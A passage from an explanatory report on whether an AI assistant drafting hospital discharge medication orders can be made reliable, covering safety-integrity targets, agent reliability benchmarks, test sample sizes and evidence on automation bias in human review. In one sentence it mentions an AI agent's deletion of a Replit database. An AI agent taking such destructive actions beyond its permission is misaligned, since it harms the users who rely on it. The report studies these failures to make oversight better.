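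### What the safeguards protect against

| Safeguard | Supplier failure | Errors in a shared model or source | Loss of the manual alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second supplier | Helps if its infrastructure is separate | Helps a little with model errors, not with source errors | No help |
| Local copies of sources | Keeps documents available, but not the model | Keeps out later errors, but also later corrections | Gives staff something to work from |
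| Fallback drills | Reduces the harm from any outage | Little help | Main protection |
| Staggered updates | Limits a faulty update, but not an outage | Limits new errors, but not existing ones | No help |

A second supplier mainly protects against outages. The hospital should ask both companies which data centres they use, and run some real work through the second model every week, since instructions written for one model may work badly with another. Running an open model on the hospital's own computers would avoid suppliers' outages, but the hospital would need the equipment and staff to do it.

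Choosing diverse models has a smaller benefit for accuracy. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to select, from a pool of 38 models, groups of five that produce text in different ways. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen without regard to diversity. This gain is useful but far smaller than five independent models would provide.

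Local copies of guidelines need an owner who makes sure each new guideline is reviewed before it enters the index, so that a bad edit to the public version doesn't reach patients automatically. This review can also delay an urgent safety correction, so corrections and withdrawals should go to a pharmacist the same day. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend keeping human-reviewed collections and preserving a variety of sources. For high-risk medicines, the hospital could compare the guideline's dose with the manufacturer's label, as long as neither was copied from the other.

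**Staggered updates** work only if the supplier lets customers stay on an older version for a while. The hospital could first run the new version on past discharges, then use it for 10 of its 200 daily orders. With so few orders, it would notice an obvious fault quickly but a subtle one slowly, so hospitals would learn more by updating in turn and sharing what they find. Waiting to update also carries a risk, because the new version may fix a security weakness.

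Fallback drills are the only direct test of whether a hospital can still work by hand. Staff could switch the assistant off for half a day on an ordinary weekday and count the orders they complete safely. If three pharmacists complete 12 orders an hour when the hospital needs 25, the hospital has to keep more trained staff, arrange help that doesn't depend on the same supplier, or decide in advance which patients can wait.

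## How reliable must such a system be, and how can that be measured?

How reliable a system must be depends on how much harm people will accept, so an organisation has to settle that before it can judge any test result. If the hospital accepts at most one harmful order in 10,000 discharges, it needs about 30,000 discharges without a harmful order to support the claim that the system meets that limit. At 200 discharges a day, that takes 150 days, and a change to the model during that time can invalidate the earlier results. Public tests of AI agents use far fewer cases, though they measure some things that can't be seen from a success rate alone.

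### How established fields set targets

Engineers in older safety-critical fields first decide what accidents they will tolerate, then derive a permitted failure rate from that. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives methods for deriving the required level of safety from the risk.

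Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion once in 2,000 years. Each dangerous rise is a demand, an occasion when the shutdown system has to act. The permitted failure rate is:

tolerable accidents per year / demands per year = 0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005 per demand

The standard groups such rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Two makers of industrial equipment, PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs, publish the same bands.

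| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands come more often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The boiler's shutdown system therefore needs SIL 2. The bands are easy to mix up. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, but that is the lower edge of the per-demand band, and the actual limit is 10⁻⁴. Leaving out the unit can cause a much bigger mistake, because 10⁻⁵ per hour is the upper limit of SIL 1.

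In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on how severe the result would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the figures in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Type of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
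| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally:

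10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA also states that these values are not goals for accident rates.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test for that long before approval. Engineers instead calculate how often several separate failures would coincide. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it won't accept a low calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts strict control of the development process as a way to reduce design errors.

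### Why the figures do not transfer directly

Such calculations work best for parts that break at random. An engineer can observe thousands of identical valves and count how many stick. A language model doesn't wear out, but if it misreads a weekly dose as a daily one, it may do so whenever the same wording appears, and so may every other copy of the model. The rate of harm then depends on how often that wording appears, which could differ a lot between hospitals.

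In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents. People may disagree about what counts as a failure, for example when an agent reaches the right result by breaking a rule. An agent may also encounter web pages and requests that nobody listed beforehand, and its software, data and users keep changing.

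These problems are easier to manage for the hospital because its assistant has one narrow job. The hospital can define a harmful order as one that reaches the pharmacy and would probably injure a patient who followed it. It knows what kinds of patients it discharges, and it can record which model, instructions and guidelines were in use. A reliability target can be meaningful under those conditions, but it won't apply to a different job or a different hospital.

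At 200 discharges a day, or 73,000 a year, one harmful order per 10,000 discharges means about seven a year. Whether that is acceptable is a judgment about harm, which testing cannot settle. It would be sensible to start by counting how many harmful orders the present staff produce, using the same definition. The target is demanding for the assistant. It allows one harmful order every 50 days, during which the four-step process would produce about 650 wrong orders if nothing caught them. Many of those might be harmless, but checks would have to stop nearly all the harmful ones.

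The per-hour column applies to the assistant because it works 200 times a day. One harmful order every 50 days is one in 1,200 hours, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is roughly 80 times the upper limit of SIL 1. A supplier could be tempted to use the per-demand column instead and advertise the assistant as meeting SIL 4, the highest level, because one harmful order in 10,000 equals the per-demand limit for that level. Even the per-hour comparison is loose, since the levels are meant for systems that protect against a hazard, and the assistant mostly does ordinary work.

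### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured reliability separately from the average success rate. They divided reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve measures of it.

| Dimension | What it means | How the study tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Repeating a task gives the same result | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Unimportant changes don't affect success | Reworded requests, tool faults and changed data formats |
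| Predictability | The agent's confidence shows when it is right | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | The agent keeps to the rules, and any violations do little harm | A language model examined the record of each run |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It tested them on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The study used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, and left out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them.

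The measure of outcome consistency is:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. If it succeeds in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes give 0.04. Five successes and five failures both give 1, because the result was the same every time. With only five runs, the score also tends to be a little too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, although its long-run score would be 0.

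This measure can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose two assistants each succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of cases and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of succeeding on every case, so its long-run score is 0.04. The first is much easier to use safely, because the hospital can find out which cases it fails on and give those to a pharmacist. But a high score alone is not evidence of safety, because an assistant that always doubles children's doses would score 1 on those cases.

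Published results can also hide inconsistency by counting a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each of five attempts, it will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999, but every time with probability only 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The first figure is useful to a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but the second is closer to the hospital's situation, because each patient gets one order and every order has to be right.

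### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline tasks have a more rigid structure, which makes consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes.

Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different sequence. That could matter a great deal in a hospital, for example if an agent checked for allergies after submitting an order instead of before.

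Most models performed well despite tool faults and changed data formats. Rewording the request lowered performance more than the technical faults did for several models, especially on GAIA. The fault test was easier than real work in one respect, because the requested action never ran when the test simulated a timeout. Unlike Li's experiments, it therefore did not test whether an agent would place a second order after a lost confirmation.

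An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Recent models were clearly better calibrated than older ones, and Claude models did best, but all the models were overconfident on the airline tasks.

A system can be well calibrated without helping anyone decide which answers to check. Suppose the hospital's assistant drafts 97% of its orders correctly and reports 97% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a pharmacist can't use those scores to find the six wrong drafts a day. That requires what the researchers call discrimination, the separate ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Discrimination did not noticeably improve on GAIA. It generally improved on the airline tasks, but for most models there, keeping only the high-confidence results was still no better than choosing at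 random.

The study's overall score for predictability combines the two abilities:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The assistant that always reports 97% would score 1 − 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.97, even though its stated confidence is no lower when it is wrong. A hospital should therefore ask for the discrimination result separately when a system is usually right.

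The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging can hide a rare disaster. Measuring safety separately seems right for medication orders too.

The study has several limits. It covers two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and language models judged the safety results. The researchers set the models' sampling randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover the strongest systems available at the end of 2026.

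The airline test is also much too small to support a target like the hospital's. It has 26 tasks, each run five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even if all the runs were independent and the agent did nothing harmful in any of them, the result would rule out only harm rates above about 2.3%, which is 230 times the hospital's target. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that such measurements could have exposed the weakness behind the Replit database deletion before release. This is plausible, but they matched their measures to the incident afterwards and did not test Replit's agent.

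### Will more capable models settle the matter?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own tests while models remain imperfect, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable model would make these tests unnecessary, and accept it for a perfect model, which would always be consistent and could safely report full confidence. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks, so that models remain well short of perfect scores.

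The last part of this reply is weak in the hospital's case. Discharge orders don't get harder when somebody writes a harder test, so models could eventually become nearly perfect at this fixed job. The study's own results give the objection some support, since calibration and rule-following both improved in newer models. Li's tests also support it somewhat, because the strongest models almost never repeated an action when its confirmation was lost.

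But the same models often duplicated the action when the first request was only slow, and better reasoning can't supply the information they lacked. More capable models still need evidence that they are reliable. A test of 100 orders is unlikely to distinguish a model that makes one harmful error in 1,000 orders from a model that makes one in 100,000, because both will probably complete the test without a harmful error.

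Recent results on realistic work also suggest that models still need to improve. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that led its general capability index.

### What task lengths show

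The best-known measure of progress in AI agents combines capability with a success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and an agent usually finishes much faster.

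GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

METR extended its tests in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 50% horizon like GPT-5's would have grown to 28–41 hours by the autumn of 2026, and an 80% horizon to 5–8 hours, so the work-week figure looks like a 50% horizon. The 80% estimate is an extrapolation, but it fits METR's observation that the two horizons have followed very similar trends.

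Even an 80% success rate is far below what a hospital needs, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of task length rises. With GPT-5's two horizons, that curve gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds and a 99.99% horizon of a tenth of a second, which is too short for anyone to do a meaningful task. The curve is useful near the success rates that METR measured, but it can't be extrapolated to the hospital's target.

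The relationship between task length and AI performance is uncertain even within the measured range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these estimates could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the pace of progress is better established than the horizons themselves.

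METR's results also show why accuracy and consistency need to be measured separately. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Its November update, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can do difficult work, but little evidence of how often it will get an easy medication order wrong.

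### How many discharges the hospital needs

The hospital can calculate how much evidence its target requires. Suppose the true rate is exactly one harmful order in 10,000. The chance of seeing none in n discharges is:

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If the true rate of harmful orders is one in 10,000 discharges, the chance of seeing none in n discharges falls to 5% at n = 29,956, or about 30,000. So if the hospital sees no harmful order in 30,000 discharges, it can reject any rate of one in 10,000 or worse at 95% confidence. An assistant with a rate that bad would pass this test at most one time in 20, but this doesn't mean that an assistant that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

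A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the target rate. The requirement grows quickly as the target gets stricter.

| Target: at most one harmful order in | Discharges needed with none harmful | Time at 200 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 299 | 1.5 days |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 days |
| 100,000 | 299,572 | About 4 years |

An assistant that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. If its true rate is one in 20,000, twice as good as required, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 discharges without a harmful order. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The hospital could plan a longer test that allows one harmful order, which would take about 47,400 discharges, or 237 days. It has to set the test's length and the number of harmful orders allowed before it starts, because extending a test after a bad result weakens the evidence.

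The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every harmful order. If reviewers found only half of them, the hospital would need 60,000 discharges. The patients in the test must resemble those who come later. If 2% of the 30,000 patients are children, the test includes only 600 of them, and finding no harmful orders among them would support only the claim that the rate for children is below about one in 200.

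Each faster way to gather evidence needs an extra assumption. Ten similar hospitals could pool their results and finish in 15 days if they ran the same system in the same way. The hospital could also run the assistant on 30,000 past discharges without sending any orders. That would reveal many drafting errors but not lost confirmations or slow requests, and experts would still have to judge the drafts.

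A third approach is to measure the assistant and a check separately and multiply their failure rates, as aviation engineers do. If one draft in 100 is harmful and the check misses one harmful draft in 100, one draft in 10,000 becomes a harmful order. Supporting each rate takes only about 300 cases, and the hospital could plant harmful drafts to test the check. But the multiplication works only if the check is at least as good at spotting the assistant's real errors as the planted ones. That may not hold if the check is also a model, because two models often miss the same thing, as the results on shared mistakes showed.

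### When a change voids the evidence

The 30,000 discharges are evidence about one particular system. A new model may make different errors, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a small change to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour. A new document collection can change which passage the search returns, even for questions that worked before. The assistant's growing memory can also change its answers during the 150 days.

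Suppliers replace their models before the 150-day test can finish. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and followed it with GPT-5.5 after 133 days. A hospital that restarted its count with each release would have had to start again before day 150.

In aviation, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how a modification affects the existing safety case, which is less drastic than starting again after every change. The result can range from a statement that the old evidence still applies to a plan for new evidence. The hospital could likewise treat correcting a phone number in a guideline differently from switching to a new model. For a revised dosing guideline, it could retest the cases that involve that medicine, and a sample of others in case the search results have changed.

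Before switching to a new model, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 past discharges and have pharmacists review only the orders that differ. If 3% differed, they would have 900 to examine, which would take 30 hours at two minutes each. This comparison can find new errors quickly, but it would miss orders that both versions get wrong in the same way. It also can't show how the new version behaves with live tools, so the hospital would still need to supervise it closely for a period after the switch.

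## Can human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors, but they often accept a wrong answer that seems to have good sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, showed doctors a language model's answers along with the passages it cited. When the model was wrong, the doctors were right about half the time before they saw its answer and about a third of the time afterwards. Their overall accuracy still rose, because the model was usually right. A hospital therefore has to find out how many wrong orders its reviewers stop, because average results can improve even when reviewers miss many of them.

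### What a reviewer needs

If a pharmacist must approve every order the discharge assistant drafts and has three hours for 200 orders, she has 54 seconds for each. Lack of time has already caused problems in court. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief containing invented legal authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the brief's errors despite having received it at the last minute.

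The pharmacist also needs the original record, because only the laboratory results would show that the draft was based on last year's kidney test. She must know enough to recognise an unsuitable dose and have the authority to refuse it. That authority is weak if every refusal delays a discharge and her manager counts the delays. MedPath, a trial registry site, lists time pressure, financial incentives for speed, and fatigue among the conditions that can make doctors less critical of AI advice.

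Keeping reviewers attentive is harder because their attention depends partly on how often errors occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading medication orders is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ. But if the assistant met the target of one harmful order in 10,000 discharges, a pharmacist who read all 200 daily drafts would see a harmful one about every 50 days. Making the assistant more accurate could therefore cause the pharmacist to miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

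### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. A biased reviewer may read everything on the screen and still give the machine's answer too much weight.

Language models could make this worse because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. The review calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Citations may also discourage checking, since a cited source can feel as if somebody has already checked it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output gets harder to verify. A link to a 60-page guideline may therefore add little protection on a busy ward.

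Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The experiment did not use a language model, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often.

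### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 tested the same bias with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

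Three doctors scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group had correct advice. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the adjusted loss on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training clearly did not eliminate the effect of wrong advice.

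### When the wrong answer comes with sources

Chanda and colleagues tested 46 doctors working in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. CORA is a retrieval system that runs the open model Llama-4 Scout. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The study produced 736 decisions, and the published counts are detailed enough to compare cases where CORA was right with cases where it was wrong.

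| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Doctor right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Doctor right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. But CORA alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the doctors did worse than the system they were reviewing. They never corrected a mistake that both they and CORA had made.

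The doctors were more likely to accept CORA's answer, right or wrong, when they thought one of its passages supported it. When they had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. No passage could actually have established a wrong answer, but one about the right disease or medicine could appear to. The doctors adopted CORA's correct answers 77% of the time when a passage seemed to support them and 34% when none did.

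The groups of 23 and 25 cases are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. Some questions may have been harder and also had more misleading passages, or doctors may have judged a passage more generously after CORA's answer persuaded them. The overall gain is also uncertain, because every doctor got a second look at each question and some might have improved without CORA.

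Showing explanations or confidence scores may not fix this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Clinical Trials Finder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 50-person trial of a remedy that combines a reminder of the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal could be falsely reassuring, because the models in the radiology study were highly confident in many of their dangerous errors.

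### Where assistance reduced errors

The best evidence that a language model can reduce errors in live care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's work. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's heart and credited the tool, saying she would have missed the sound "on any other day". A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

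Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinicians, some of whom had an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had the tool. It averted about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. These figures imply that roughly a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error, which left far more room for improvement than there is in a system that is already right 97% of the time.

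The workflow differed from the experiments in several ways. The clinicians formed and recorded their own view before the model looked for problems. The model ran automatically whenever a clinician moved on from an important field in the record. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow bell offered optional advice, and a red pop-up required the clinician to read and acknowledge it. Penda had tried running the check later, when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but that was often too late because the clinician had already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

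An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda then had to set the threshold for red alerts carefully, because too many could lead clinicians to ignore them. During the study, the share of visits with a first red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians using the tool. They may have learned to give better care, though part of the fall may have come from learning to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

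OpenAI made the underlying model and helped to run that study. Better notes can also make care look better than it was. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured what happened to 9,691 patients under 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was also compatible with no benefit. Experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool. So there is good evidence that the tool improved recorded care, but not yet that it improved patients' health.

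The trial also showed that people can ignore good warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases, so most of the unjustified responses must have been to good alerts. A hospital that trains its staff to avoid automation bias could easily lead them to ignore good alerts.

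Doctors do not always adopt AI advice in ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it does not show that they would have caught a wrong answer.

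### Loss of skill

A reviewer who stops doing the work may become worse at judging it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, and concerns AI that marks possible growths on the video, not language models. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

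A Norwegian trial did not find such a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar tool. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
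| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the tool was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. But the results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable concern, but the evidence for it is mixed. Finding polyps on a moving image also differs greatly from checking a medication order, so a hospital can't apply either study's figures to medication checks.

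### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide a large record of failed review outside experiments. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The lawyers' cases are more relevant here because a lawyer has a professional duty to check a filing, and anyone can look up whether a case exists.

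In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief with at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that ChatGPT had generated those too. In June 2023, the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 jointly, citing their bad faith after the problem came to light.

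The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It leaves out errors that a lawyer caught before filing or that nobody noticed. Not every entry records a penalty. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026, and 116 of them recorded a professional sanction. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the database can't show how often review fails.

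New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools, and he does not consider the total very large. If he is right about the cause, the fall is weak evidence that lawyers have become better reviewers. By Vaquill's count, American lawyers also had 361 entries in 2026 by mid-October, compared with 207 in all of 2025.

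Some of these lawyers probably never read the cases. So the record is strong evidence that a duty to review doesn't guarantee a review, but weaker evidence about what careful reviewers miss. Some errors are also much harder to catch than an invented case. Hicks points out, for example, that noticing a harmful concession takes a lawyer who knows the client.

### Four ways to arrange the review

| Design | Errors that get through | Main advantage |
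| --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves every item | Convincing errors, and any error the person is too tired or rushed to notice | No item goes out unseen |
| A person approves only flagged items | Everything the flagging software misses, plus flagged errors the person accepts | More time for each doubtful item |
| A person samples items afterwards | Every error, at least once | Measures the error rate cheaply |
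| The person decides before seeing the machine's answer | Mistakes that both make, and right answers the person abandons | Gives an independent judgement and keeps skills in use |

With the hospital's assumed figures, about 13 of the 200 daily drafts are wrong. If pharmacists read every draft and catch 70% of the errors, about 4 wrong orders a day get through. If software instead flags 80% of the wrong drafts and pharmacists read only the flagged drafts, almost 6 get through at the same catch rate. Flagging does better only if pharmacists catch more than 87.5% of the flagged errors. They might, because they would have more time and would see errors more often. If the software flagged 40 drafts a day, about one in four would be wrong, compared with one in 15 among all drafts.

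Checking a sample of orders after they have gone out can't protect the patients they were for, and it is slow to find rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 1,000 and pharmacists check a random 5% of orders, they will find it about once in 100 days. By then, about 20 patients will have received a faulty order. Sampling works better alongside flagging, because a random sample of unflagged orders shows what the software misses.

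Having the pharmacist decide first takes the most work, since she does the whole job herself. It also doesn't remove automation bias. The dermatologists had all committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. A stricter version would send disagreements to a second pharmacist instead of letting the first one switch. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than having two opinions.

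The two opinions also have to be independent. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a clinician's diagnosis as though it had reached it independently. The hospital should therefore keep the pharmacist's answer out of the model's context until both answers are complete. It could reserve this design for high-risk medicines and use flagging and sampling for the rest.

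### Does a person in the loop make the system safe?

Suppliers and managers often argue that a system is safe because a person makes the final decision. This argument has some merit. A pharmacist can telephone the ward, notice that a patient can't swallow tablets, or refuse an order that no written rule forbids. She may also know things that were never recorded and are therefore unavailable to a second model reading the same record.

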